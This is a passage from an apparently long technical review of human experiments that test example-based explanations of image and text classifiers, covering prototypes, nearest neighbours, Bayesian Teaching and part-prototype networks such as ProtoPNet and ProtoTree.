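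The human test was a pilot with four men. Each question showed a photograph and six groups of one kind of animal, such as red fox and kit fox, and asked which group the photograph belonged to. Each man answered 21 questions, the first three for practice. The amount of material for each group was the same in every condition except the one with 100 images.

| What people saw for each group | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
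|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Randomly chosen images | 55% | 1.31 |
| 100 images | 56% | 1.86 |

Kim and colleagues call a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". But the pilot scored answers against the animal's true group and used no classifier, so it measured decision accuracy.

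It was also very small. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides for the Gatsby Machine Learning Journal Club, says there were three or four participants, and Kim's own slides list three. The standard deviations were 20 points with criticisms and 41 without, so we can conclude almost nothing from a 12.5-point gap between such small groups.

In the published NIPS reviews (2016), one reviewer raised another objection, that randomly chosen criticisms might have worked just as well. A second noted that the method resembles existing ways of finding outliers and asked why Kim and colleagues had not compared it with any of them. *Comparative Document Summarisation via Classification* later reported a crowdsourced test in which workers sorted articles into groups about 7% more accurately when a variant of the MMD criterion had chosen the articles that summarised each group. This test also measured sorting, and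 workers did not have to predict a classifier's output.

### Choosing examples with a model of the reader

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) selects examples using both the classifier and a model of the reader. It treats explanation as a kind of teaching, in which a teacher picks examples that will lead a pupil to a certain conclusion and so needs some idea of how the pupil reasons. In this method, the conclusion is the classifier's output on a particular photograph, and the pupil is a computer model.

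The method gives each candidate set of examples a score *L*, the probability that the pupil model would give the classifier's output after seeing that set. It then selects a set with probability

*P*(set) = *L*(set) / (sum of *L* over all candidate sets).

Each set has four photographs, two from the category that the classifier chose and two from an alternative. For each pair, the pupil model calculates how probable the new photograph's representation would be if the photograph belonged to the same category as the pair. *L* is this probability for the classifier's category, divided by the sum of the probabilities for both categories.

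For simplicity, suppose each photograph is represented by a single number. The pupil model places a bell curve near each pair. The curve's centre is Ψ/(2Ψ + 1) times the sum of the pair and its variance is Ψ/(2Ψ + 1) + 1, where Ψ measures how much categories differ from one another compared with the variation inside each. With Ψ = 2, the centre is 0.4 times the sum and the variance is 1.4. Suppose the new photograph is at 1 and shows a barn with a flagpole, and the classifier outputs "flagpole". If there were only three candidate sets, their scores would be as follows.

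| Two flagpole photographs | Two barn photographs | Centres of the curves | *L* | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.5 | −2 and −3 | 1 and −2 | 0.96 | 64% |
| 4 and 6 | −2 and −3 | 4 and −2 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 4 and 6 | 0.5 and 2 | 4 and 1 | 0.04 | 3% |

In the top row, the new photograph lies close to the flagpole examples and far from the barn examples, so the pupil model agrees with the classifier. With the examples in the bottom row, it would answer "barn". In practice there are around 10¹¹ possible sets of examples for each photograph, and Yang and colleagues searched about a million of them.

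Their pupil model uses the same network and parameters as the classifier. They defend this choice by noting that the network learned from human labels and predicts human labels well. Still, the choice assumes that the network's measure of similarity between photographs matches readers' judgements. Other researchers have trained the similarity measure on human judgements instead.

Yang and colleagues apply the same idea to pixels to make heatmaps. They repeatedly cover random parts of a photograph, record how probable the classifier's category remains, and average the masks, weighted by those probabilities. The heatmap marks regions as important if the category stays probable when they are visible.

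### The two-choice experiment

The classifier was a version of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, with a new final layer that produces the probabilities required by the method. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Yang and colleagues told workers on Mechanical Turk that a robot had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes. On each of 150 trials, the workers saw a photograph and two categories and chose the category they thought the robot would pick. They received no feedback.

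The classifier was right on 50 trials and wrong on 100. When it was wrong, the two options were the true category and the classifier's mistaken one, so people who recognised the object had to choose an answer they knew was wrong in order to match the classifier. This is forward simulation, and people who project their own beliefs onto the classifier score badly on it. Someone who identified every object correctly and assumed that the classifier did too would match it on all 50 correct outputs and none of the 100 errors, for a fidelity of 33%.

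The 631 participants were spread over 15 conditions. Some saw the categories' names and others only "Category A" and "Category B". Participants saw no examples, "helpful" examples or "random" ones, and either no heatmap or one of two styles of heatmap. Helpful sets had an *L* above 0.8. Yang and colleagues chose the random sets so that their *L* values were spread evenly from 0 to 1, instead of using an ordinary random draw. About two in five of the random sets therefore had an *L* below 0.4 and led the pupil model to favour the category that the classifier had not chosen.

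The main comparison is between 76 people who saw only the photograph and the category names and 66 who also saw helpful examples and heatmaps.

| Trials | No explanation | Helpful examples and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 49.83% | 55.04% |
| The 100 errors | 32.54% | 43.98% |
| The 50 correct outputs | 85.26% | 78.90% |

All three differences are statistically significant. With explanations, people predicted the classifier's errors much better and its correct outputs somewhat worse. The overall gain therefore depends on the proportion of errors in the test. At the same rates, explanations would have raised fidelity from 58.9% to 61.4% if half the trials had been errors, but lowered it from 74.7% to 71.9% if the classifier had been right 80% of the time. The two groups would have equal fidelity at a classifier accuracy of about 64%.

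It isn't clear that the explanations helped people tell the classifier's errors from its correct outputs. The odds that a person would choose the false category rose by a factor of about 1.6 when the classifier was wrong and about 1.5 when it was right. People who had simply become more suspicious of the classifier would show much the same pattern. Since there were twice as many errors as correct outputs, extra suspicion would raise the total score.

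Both explanations could also leak the answer. The method chose the examples to lead a reader to the classifier's output on the photograph in the question, and the heatmap marked the regions that supported that output. A reader could guess the output from seeing the flagpole highlighted and the barn blurred out.

### Examples and heatmaps did different jobs

Yang and colleagues then used all the conditions to estimate the effect of each component. They report each effect as a change in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a match. A rise of 0.5 would increase a 50% chance of a match to about 62%.

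| Comparison | When the classifier was wrong | When the classifier was right |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps versus none | +0.43 | −0.56 |
| Any examples versus none | +0.02 (p = .49) | −0.13 (p = .11) |
| Helpful versus random examples | +0.06 (p = .08) | +0.77 |

Examples had no significant effect on either kind of trial. Heatmaps raised fidelity on errors and lowered it on correct outputs, as in the main comparison. The examples therefore contributed little to the 11-point improvement in predicting errors, although the group that achieved it saw both examples and heatmaps.

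Helpful examples did better than random ones, but only when the classifier was right. In those cases, the random sets, many of which were misleading, seem to have hurt people more than the helpful ones helped them. Since examples made little difference overall, a rough calculation from the coefficients puts helpful examples about 0.25 above no examples on correct outputs and random ones about 0.5 below.

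The statistical model allowed for differences between people but not between photographs. Its p-values therefore support generalizing the result to new participants on these 150 trials, but a different set of photographs could give different effects.

Yang and colleagues also tested how people rate the explanations. They showed 74 other people a photograph, its category and two pairs of examples, and asked which pair they thought had influenced the classifier more. People chose the helpful pair over a random one 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and over a deliberately unhelpful one 64% of the time.

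### Why examples can reinforce belief projection

People who have no other information about a classifier tend to assume that it classifies things as they would. Yang and colleagues connect this to psychological research finding that people start from their own beliefs and preferences when they predict one another.

To test whether people project their own beliefs onto the classifier, Yang and colleagues asked seven raters whether they could match the photographs in each trial to the two category names. If people project their beliefs, they should expect the classifier to succeed on the categories they find easy, and they did. Familiar categories raised fidelity when the classifier was right and lowered it when the classifier was wrong, and both effects were large (+1.10 and −0.92 in log-odds).

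Examples can strengthen this habit because they teach people about the categories. Someone who can't tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier may learn the difference from two photographs of each, and then identify the dog in the question more reliably. That person will match the classifier more often when it is right, but will predict its answer wrongly when it has confused the two breeds. The results partly fit this account. Examples helped most with unfamiliar categories on trials where the classifier was right, and Yang and colleagues conclude that in such cases helpful examples reinforce what people already believe.

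When the classifier was wrong, the helpful sets were supposed to counteract the habit, since the method had chosen them to lead the reader to the classifier's mistaken category. People mostly didn't predict that category. One likely reason is that they already knew what a barn looked like, and two photographs of flagpoles were not enough to make them expect the mistake. The examples also don't show which feature misled the classifier, so someone might see the flagpole in the picture and still have no reason to think the classifier would choose it over the barn.

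### Software in place of the reader

Bayesian Teaching depends on a computer model that predicts how a reader will respond. If such a model were accurate, researchers could use it to test explanations as well as choose them, without recruiting anyone. In Yang and colleagues' study, the pupil model predicted, for every helpful set, at least an 80% chance that a reader would match the classifier. Among people who saw helpful examples with heatmaps, fidelity was 79% when the classifier was right but only 44% when it was wrong. In the conditions with examples, a set's *L* value predicted human fidelity when the classifier was right but not when it was wrong (p = .89). The readers, unlike the pupil model, had prior beliefs about the robot to overcome.

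Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) proposed a general version of this idea, called SimEvals, in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. They train a machine-learning model, the agent, on the same information that a participant would see. For forward simulation, they give the agent many inputs with their explanations, and use the classifier's output as the correct answer. They then measure the agent's accuracy on new inputs. If the agent can't learn to predict the output from the explanations, researchers may decide not to spend money testing those explanations with people.

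Chen and colleagues compared the agent with people on three tasks. For forward simulation, they used the human results from Hase and Bansal's experiment.

| Explanation | Agent trained on 16 items | People |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| Anchor | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| None | 82.3% | 70.7% |

The order is the same, but this is weak confirmation because the human scores have margins of error of 7 to 9 points. The second task, in which participants had to say whether a model's output would rise if one feature of the input increased, gave clearer results. With LIME, the agent scored 99.7% and people 69.4%. With the other explanations or none, the agent scored between 60% and 65% and people between 41% and 49%. In the third task, detecting a fault in a model's training data, the two explanations that helped the agent most also helped people most. Each group in the last two tasks had only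 20 people.

Chen and colleagues stress that the agent's accuracy doesn't estimate a person's, and that only large gaps between explanations are likely to carry over to people. The agent reached 99.7% accuracy and people reached 69.4%, since many of them never worked out how to use the same information.

SimEvals also has not shown much about examples yet. Chen and colleagues left out Hase and Bansal's prototypes, saying that none of the newer methods had outperformed the standard ones. That was true in the forward test, but prototypes had the largest gain in the counterfactual test. An agent shown examples could also score well just by copying their labels, as participants could in the Proto-lm test.

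Language models seem a better substitute for readers, since they can read the same instructions as a participant and know what reviews and job titles mean. But Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that this knowledge causes problems. They gave language models a description of a text-classification task and asked them to predict a classifier's output on 20 new texts. Some prompts also included 20 other texts with the classifier's outputs, and some added explanations, which were lists of concepts inside the classifier, scores for important words, or reasons in prose. As in Hase and Bansal's test, the classifier was right on half the texts.

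On several datasets, the simulators scored above 70% when given only the task description and class names. On a balanced set, a score of 70% means matching at least 40% of the classifier's errors, perhaps because the same texts are hard for both. Adding explanations changed few predictions. On IMDB film reviews, the simulators nearly always gave the true label, whatever the prompt contained. Poché and colleagues suggest that the simulators mostly solve the task themselves, much as people do when they project their beliefs. Telling the simulators to imitate the classifier, even where they disagreed with it, generally lowered their scores.

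The explanations helped somewhat more on harder tasks. The gains were clearest when the classifier had to separate emotions such as anger and annoyance, which simulators couldn't easily distinguish using only the class names.

Poché and colleagues did not test prototypes or neighbours. The closest they came was showing the simulators 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, which often left the simulators' predictions unchanged. The examples may have been uninformative, or the simulators may have ignored them, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so stronger models may make better use of examples.

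A common way to stop simulators from solving the task themselves is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 1". Poché and colleagues showed that this creates a different shortcut. They made up an explanation that only named the original class. It contained no information about how the classifier works, but it outscored every real concept method because it revealed what "Class 1" meant. They recommend using an explanation like this as a baseline, including extra classifier errors, testing several simulators, and choosing tasks that the simulators can't easily solve unaided.

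Examples would be especially prone to this problem, since a dentist's biography labeled "Class 1" reveals what Class 1 is. One control would be to show a second group of simulators the same number of randomly chosen cases under the same anonymous labels. Those cases would also reveal the classes, so any advantage the method's examples still had would have to come from how the method chose them.

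## Nearest neighbours shown beside an image prediction

Bayesian Teaching searches about a million sets of photographs to explain a single output. A method that needs much less computation shows people the training photographs that the classifier represents as most similar to the new one. Researchers call it post hoc ("after the fact") because it works on an ordinary classifier that is already trained.

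### How the search works

The designers run every training photograph through the network and store its representation. When a new photograph arrives, they compute its representation in the same way and display the few training photographs whose representations are closest. This doesn't change the network, so its accuracy stays the same. The neighbours displayed depend on the layer the representation comes from, the distance measure and the classes searched.

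An image network computes a representation at each layer. Early layers respond mostly to edges and textures, and later ones to larger shapes and objects. In a pilot study for *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen compared neighbours from the four main stages of ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Neighbours from the last stage helped people most, so the main study used those.

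They measured straight-line distance. Another common choice is cosine distance, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths. In the earlier table of film reviews, the new review at (3, 4) points in the same direction as "A delight from first frame to last" at (6, 8), so the cosine distance between them is 0. That makes "A delight from first frame to last" the nearest neighbour, although it came third by straight-line distance.

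A search for nearest neighbours can cover the whole training set or only the predicted class. The classifier labels the new film review positive, but the second-closest review by straight-line distance is "Slow, and then slower", which is negative. A search of only the positive reviews would miss it, and the reader would not know that a negative review was so close. Nguyen and colleagues searched only the predicted class, so their three neighbours always came from that class, even when the prediction was wrong.

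The network does not use post hoc neighbours to compute the label, so deleting every stored photograph would not change its output. The neighbours are still relevant to the label because photographs with similar representations usually get similar scores.

### Three neighbours, a heatmap or neither

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 320 people online, of whom 161 judged ImageNet photographs and 159 judged photographs of dogs from 120 breeds. After some practice, each person answered 30 test questions. Each question showed a photograph, the network's label and its confidence score (the probability the network assigned to that label). People had to say whether the label was right, so the experiment measured how well they detected the network's errors.

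One group saw only this information. Other groups also saw either three neighbours or one of three kinds of heatmap. GradCAM, a widely used heatmap method, marks the regions that contributed most to the score of the predicted class. For each dataset, the network had labelled 150 of the photographs correctly and 150 wrongly. Another 150 were adversarial, meaning the researchers had computed tiny pixel changes that made the network mislabel them.

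| Display | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score alone | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Confidence score and GradCAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Confidence score and three neighbours | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, the neighbours group did significantly better than the GradCAM group. Nguyen and colleagues don't report a significant difference between the neighbours group and the group shown only confidence scores, and a rough test on the published means and spreads gives a p-value of about .05. On dogs, the neighbours group did significantly worse than the confidence-only group. Two-thirds of the labels were wrong, so a person who rejected every label would have scored 67%, more than any group achieved on dogs.

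Before each question, all participants, including those who received no explanations, saw a dictionary definition of the label and three random training photographs of that class. The network had labelled all three correctly with high confidence. The experiment therefore measured what the nearest neighbours add to these examples.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran the ImageNet test on 11 researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The six who saw neighbours averaged 76.67%, and the five who saw GradCAM averaged 68.00%. With so few people, this gap could easily be chance (p is about .09 by the same rough test). No expert worked from confidence scores alone, so the result doesn't show whether either explanation helped.

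### Why neighbours helped on some dogs and hurt on others

The overall scores combine two abilities, accepting right labels and rejecting wrong ones, which the next table separates. Nguyen and colleagues don't report the three figures marked "about", but these can be calculated from the other scores because adversarial photographs made up a third of the test.

| Photographs | Correct answer | Confidence alone | Three neighbours |
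|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, right label | Accept | 85.62% | 89.28% |
| ImageNet, wrong label | Reject | 60.80% | 63.33% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | Reject | about 71% | 75.07% |
| Dogs, right label | Accept | 75.14% | 79.56% |
| Dogs, wrong label | Reject | 41.71% | 33.01% |
| Dogs, adversarial | Reject | about 68% | about 58% |

Neighbours helped people with every kind of ImageNet photograph. One adversarial photograph showed a bee-eater that the network labelled a lorikeet. Its three neighbours showed lorikeets with blue and orange plumage that the bee-eater lacked, so people could see the mistake. Neighbours also helped people accept correct labels for unclear photographs. One such photograph, labelled "caldron", showed a man standing over a large pot, and its neighbours included a training photograph of the same man.

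With dogs, neighbours mostly made people more willing to accept the network's labels. People shown neighbours accepted 73.40% of the labels on natural dog photographs, compared with 66.67% for people shown only confidence scores. When the network mistakes an Eskimo dog for a malamute, the closest malamutes look very much like the dog in the photograph, and few people know the breeds well enough to see the difference. Adversarial changes caused the same problem when they made the network label a collie as a Shetland sheepdog, because the search then returned sheepdogs that looked like the collie.

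Nguyen and colleagues report that neighbours gave the best result on natural dog photographs, at 82.88%. This figure is an estimate of people's accuracy on photographs in their usual proportions, about 71% of which the network labels correctly with high confidence. On those photographs, people shown neighbours accepted 97.46% of the labels and people shown only confidence scores accepted 86.67%, a difference that adds 7.7 points to the estimate. On wrong labels, the neighbours group did worse at every level of difficulty. When the six kinds of natural photograph were weighted equally, the neighbours group scored 56.73% and the confidence-score group scored 58.33%.

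A rule that accepted every label with a confidence of at least 0.5 reached 81.14% on dogs without human help. The estimate of 82.88% is slightly higher, but it leaves out some ranges of confidence, so the two figures cover different photographs.

### What judging a label says about predicting it

Error detection and forward simulation can have opposite correct answers, as with the sarcastic film review. A person who knew every true label would score 100% on Nguyen and colleagues' error-detection test, but always giving the true label in forward simulation on the same 450 photographs would score 33%.

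Neighbours might still teach people to predict the network's output. Someone who sees that the network represents Eskimo dogs and malamutes similarly could expect it to confuse them again. But Nguyen and colleagues gave no feedback after the practice questions, and they showed the label with every photograph they asked about. The display also can't be used unchanged in a forward test, because neighbours that all come from the predicted class reveal the answer.

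### Wrong digits that seem less wrong

A group at University College Dublin ran two similar experiments, with 349 people, on handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images (Ford, Kenny and Keane, *Play MNIST For Me!*, 2020). Their "twin system" pairs a neural network with a nearest-neighbour search and uses weights from the network to decide which features count most in the search. People who saw neighbours rated the network's errors as more correct than people who saw none did. Trust in the network fell once more than 4% of its labels were wrong.

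*Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) reports three studies in which the classifier's error rate ranged from 3% to 60%. People who saw nearest neighbours still recognised the classifier's errors but rated them as less wrong. The neighbours did not change their ratings of correct labels.

These ratings can be interpreted in two ways. Suppose the network classifies a badly drawn 4 as a 9, and the display shows three 9s with the same nearly closed loop. A higher rating might mean that seeing the neighbours led the person to accept a mistake. It might also mean that the person now understood why the network output "9", which would help them predict its output for the next untidy 4. A forward test on new digits could distinguish the two, but the group asked for ratings instead.

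Almost everyone in those studies could read the digits easily. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, gave 96 English speakers both MNIST digits and digits in Kannada, an Indian script they were unlikely to know, and showed three neighbours with every item. With the Kannada digits, people were slower and worse at telling right labels from wrong ones. Because every group saw neighbours, the study shows that expertise matters but not whether neighbours make up for a lack of it.

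Whole photographs may also leave people unsure which part the network found similar. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, tried to fix this by drawing a box around the most important region of the new photograph. Their program then searched the 50 nearest neighbours for the region with the most similar representation, considering only regions that mattered to the network. In one example, the network labelled a pot pie decorated with lemons as "lemon", and the boxes linked the lemon slice on the pie to the flesh of a lemon in a training photograph.

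The researchers showed 24 misclassified ImageNet photographs to 163 people, half with boxes and half without, and asked how strongly they agreed that each label was correct. The boxes had no clear effect overall. The researchers then picked out the photographs whose wrong labels people found plausible. For four of these, in one of the two sets of photographs, the average rating was 3.04 out of 5 with boxes and 2.83 without. The p-value of .036 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .07. Because the researchers chose this comparison after looking at the data, it's weak evidence even about ratings.

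### When the neighbours decide the label

In all of these studies, the neighbours explain a network that doesn't need them to make its prediction. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022), Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen tested classifiers that use neighbours to choose the label. The simplest finds the 20 training photographs whose ResNet-50 representations are closest to the input's by cosine distance, and outputs their most common class. It was right on 74.77% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 76.13% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

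People saw up to five of the neighbours that counted as votes for the winning class, but none that counted as votes for other classes. Only the confidence score, which was the winning class's share of the 20 votes, showed whether other classes had received any.

The researchers also built classifiers that compare small patches of photographs. These classifiers take the 50 photographs closest to the input, re-rank them by their five best pairs of matching patches and choose the most common label among the top 20. One input showed an ibex, a kind of wild goat, against a cloudy blue sky. The simple classifier labelled it "parachute" because its neighbours were parachutes in similar skies. A patch classifier called CHM-Corr matched the animal and output "ibex".

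About 60 people tested each method on each dataset. As in the 2021 study, they accepted or rejected a label shown to them, but this time half of the labels were correct. The second dataset covered 200 bird species.

| Classifier and display | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no explanation | 81.56% | 65.50% |
| Simple neighbour classifier, up to five neighbours | 75.76% | 64.75% |
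| CHM-Corr, neighbours only | 77.56% | 65.72% |
| CHM-Corr, neighbours with matching patches marked | 77.23% | 69.72% |

Comparisons between classifiers are hard to interpret because each group judged different photographs and different mistakes, and some classifiers may make errors that are easier to spot. The two CHM-Corr rows are easier to compare because they differ only in whether the patches are marked. Marking the patches made almost no difference on ImageNet but added 4 points on birds.

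People tended to agree with the predicted label for birds, as they had for dogs. Those who saw the simple classifier's neighbours rejected only 33.22% of its wrong labels, while people with no explanation rejected 41.22% of the ordinary network's wrong labels. People who saw marked patches rejected 53.45% of wrong labels, but they also rejected more of the right ones. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen suggest that the marks sometimes fell on background or other uninformative patches, which gave people a reason to doubt the label.

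The ibex photograph could be the basis of a good prediction test. Someone who had seen five parachutes beside it would have reason to expect the model to answer "parachute" for other animals photographed against a cloudy sky. The experimenters could show people such photographs without labels and count how often they predicted "parachute". In the actual experiment, people could reject "parachute" simply because they recognised a goat.

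### Doctors, heartbeats and untested predictions

Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, built a display for a network that sorts electrical recordings of single heartbeats into a normal class and three abnormal ones. The display shows a heartbeat's 50 nearest neighbours from all classes, by straight-line distance in the network's last hidden layer. A chart counts the neighbours in each class, and the user can overlay their recordings. One heartbeat had 30 neighbours from an abnormal class and 20 normal ones, so a doctor could look for the feature that separated the two groups.

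Eleven physicians and three medical students worked through 12 heartbeats with each version of the display, and the network was wrong on four of every 12. Participants agreed with 48% of the wrong labels when they saw neighbours and 73% when LIME highlighted the important parts of the trace. They agreed with 70% of the right labels with neighbours and 64% with LIME. These results are better than those for dogs and birds, perhaps because the participants knew the subject and could see neighbours from competing classes. But each figure for wrong labels comes from 56 judgements, and "not sure" counted as not agreeing. Like the photograph studies, this one measured how people responded to a label they had already seen.

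Another version of the display let participants stretch, compress, amplify or dampen the trace and watch the neighbours change. Some used this to attempt counterfactual simulation without being asked. One physician correctly guessed that the network had called a beat abnormal because it was narrow, and that stretching it would make the output normal. "If I can predict what's going to happen I'm more likely to be confident", the physician said.

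Other participants expected an edit to shift the network's prediction for a beat towards an abnormal class, but it shifted towards normal. The abnormal classes were rare in the training data, so the network learned them less well. Suresh and colleagues describe these episodes but didn't record how often participants guessed correctly, which would have given a measure of fidelity.

### A direct test of prediction

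Experiments on explanations still often measure people's decisions. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), for example, compares example-based explanations with three other styles by their effect on users' accuracy. *Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) tests forward simulation instead. In that study, 149 people on Mechanical Turk predicted whether a classifier would label a photograph as related to baseball.

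The classifier represented each image as 4,096 numbers from a network trained on ImageNet and passed them to a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote. To find neighbours, the researchers used t-SNE, which turns long lists of numbers into positions on a flat map while trying to keep similar items close together. They showed the four photographs nearest to the input on that map, whatever their class. Because the map distorts some distances, these may not have been the four closest in the classifier's representation.

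Each person made predictions for three blocks of 20 photographs and learned the classifier's output after each one. Nobody saw neighbours in the first block, but one group saw them in the second and third. The classifier was right on 14 photographs in each block.

| Correct predictions out of 20 | No neighbours | Neighbours from block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Block 2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
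| Block 3 | 12.8 | 14.3 |

In the last block, neighbours raised fidelity from 64% to 71.5%, which was a highly significant difference. However, a person who recognised baseball reliably and assumed that the classifier was always right would have scored 14 without any neighbours. The group without neighbours did worse than that, so some of its members must have tried to guess when the classifier was wrong and done so badly. The neighbours may have helped mainly by preventing these bad guesses.

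Better recognition of baseball can't explain the gain, because people shown neighbours became worse at it. Everyone also gave their own answer for each photograph. The neighbours group was right 98.9% of the time in the first block, then 92.4% and 93.4% after the neighbours appeared, while the other group stayed at about 98%. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that the neighbours changed how people saw the photograph itself. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, those who gave their own answers as predictions would have scored about 13.5 in the last block, slightly below the neighbours group's 14.3.

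People may have used the neighbours as votes, counting how many of the four photographs showed baseball. This would explain why they predicted better when more of the photographs matched the classifier's output. Counting is a sensible way to predict a classifier that treats similar photographs alike, but it does not require any idea of which features the classifier uses. Some people did form such ideas, including one successful participant who concluded that the field and the players' uniforms mattered more to the classifier than bats and gloves.

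Glasgow and colleagues had no group that saw four random photographs, and they kept the neighbours on the screen during every prediction in the last two blocks. A fourth block without the neighbours would have tested whether people had learned something about the classifier that they could apply to a photograph on its own.

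## Image classifiers that match parts to prototypes

Part-prototype networks compare regions of a new photograph with small patches from their training photographs, then compute the label from the strength of the resemblances. The patches therefore help determine the output, unlike post hoc neighbours.

Researchers often sum up this kind of explanation as "this looks like that". *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 papers from leading venues, selected from 1,395 that cite ProtoPNet, the network that started the field. Forty-five propose methods and only three are analyses. The survey lists the lack of a standard way to evaluate these networks as one of the field's open problems.

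### How ProtoPNet scores a bird

Most tests of these networks use CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns ten prototypes for each species, or 2,000 in all. It divides a photograph into a grid and computes a separate representation for each cell. It then measures the distance *d* from every cell to every prototype and converts it into a similarity. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, give the formula as

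similarity = log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε)),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Each prototype keeps only its highest similarity, which comes from the cell that matches it best. The last layer multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up for each species.

Suppose a photograph shows a red bird on a branch, and the grid has only three cells, with the head at (1, 4), the wing at (4, 2) and the branch at (0, 0). The network distinguishes two species and has two prototypes for each.

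| Prototype | Position | Best match | *d*² | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal's head | (1, 4.5) | Head | 0.25 | 1.61 |
| Cardinal's wing | (4, 0) | Wing | 4 | 0.22 |
| Tanager's head | (2, 4) | Head | 1 | 0.69 |
| Tanager's wing | (4, 1) | Wing | 1 | 0.69 |

At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. With these weights, "cardinal" scores 1.61 + 0.22 − 0.5 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 1.14 and "tanager" scores 0.69 + 0.69 − 0.5 × (1.61 + 0.22) = 0.47, so the classifier outputs "cardinal".

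If a bird's head matches a cardinal prototype and its wing matches a tanager prototype, someone who knew only this could not predict the classifier's output. They would also need to know how similar each part is to its prototype. Similarity rises steeply as the distance between them approaches zero, so one very close match outweighs two moderate ones.

Training has three steps. The network first learns its representations and prototypes together, which draws each photograph towards prototypes of its own species and away from the others. It then replaces each prototype with the representation of the nearest training patch from the same species, so that there is a real patch to show people. Finally, it adjusts the last layer's weights, with a penalty that discourages negative weights. Some prototypes still represent the background, and an optional pruning step removes them.

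### ProtoTree's chain of tests

ProtoTree, which Meike Nauta and colleagues introduced in 2021, arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. Each branching point holds one patch. The network takes one branch if some region of the photograph is similar enough to the patch and the other if not. It repeats this until it reaches an end point labeled with a species.

For the same red bird, suppose that similarity is exp(−*d*²) and that a part counts as present if its similarity is above 0.5. The first test is for a crested head, with its prototype at (1, 4.5). The similarity is exp(−0.25), or 0.78, so the crest is present. The next test is for a barred wing, with its prototype at (5, 3). The closest region is the wing, at a squared distance of 2, which gives a similarity of 0.14, so the barred wing is absent and the output is "cardinal". If it had been present, the output would have been "blue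 jay".

During training, ProtoTree follows both branches and weights them by how closely the image matches the prototype. In this example, "cardinal" would receive 0.78 × 0.86, or 67% of the total weight, and "blue jay" 11%. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, report that ProtoTree's designers claim a trained tree can follow a single path instead without losing accuracy.

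A single path through a ProtoTree is easy to read, but a person following it has to judge each patch as the network does. The ProtoTree for birds has 511 tests, and a photograph passes through up to ten of them. If a person had an independent 90% chance of agreeing with the network on each test, they would take the same path through all ten 35% of the time.

### What HIVE asked people

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports the first human studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. (The first author, Sunnie Kim, is not the Kim who developed MMD-critic.) It covers 19 studies, with 50 people from Mechanical Turk in each, and compares the two networks with two heatmap methods, GradCAM and BagNet. BagNet is a classifier that adds up the evidence for each class from small regions of the image and chooses the class with the highest total.

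The researchers used birds because few people can tell 200 species apart, and they hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. A control group without explanations could only have guessed, so the researchers compared each score with chance.

The original explanations were too complicated to use unchanged. A ProtoPNet explanation of a single prediction consists of ten prototypes, the photographs they came from, heatmaps, similarity scores and weights. After pilot studies, Kim and colleagues kept mainly the pairs of prototype and matched region, and asked people to rate how similar each pair looked. For ProtoTree, they showed participants all but the last two of the network's decisions and asked them to make those two themselves.

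There were two main tasks. In the agreement task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right; this tests error detection. In the distinction task, they used the explanations to choose the correct class from four, which measures decision accuracy.

| Method | Accepted when the model was right | Accepted when the model was wrong | Chose the correct class out of four, model right |
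|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations incline people to believe a prediction even when it is wrong. The evidence for this is weaker for ProtoPNet than for ProtoTree. People accepted 62.8% of ProtoTree's wrong predictions, which is clearly above 50%. They accepted 53.6% of ProtoPNet's, but varied so much that this is statistically indistinguishable from 50%. ProtoPNet's explanations also helped people somewhat in telling right predictions from wrong ones, since they accepted right ones about 20 points more often. For ProtoTree the gap was only about 3 points.

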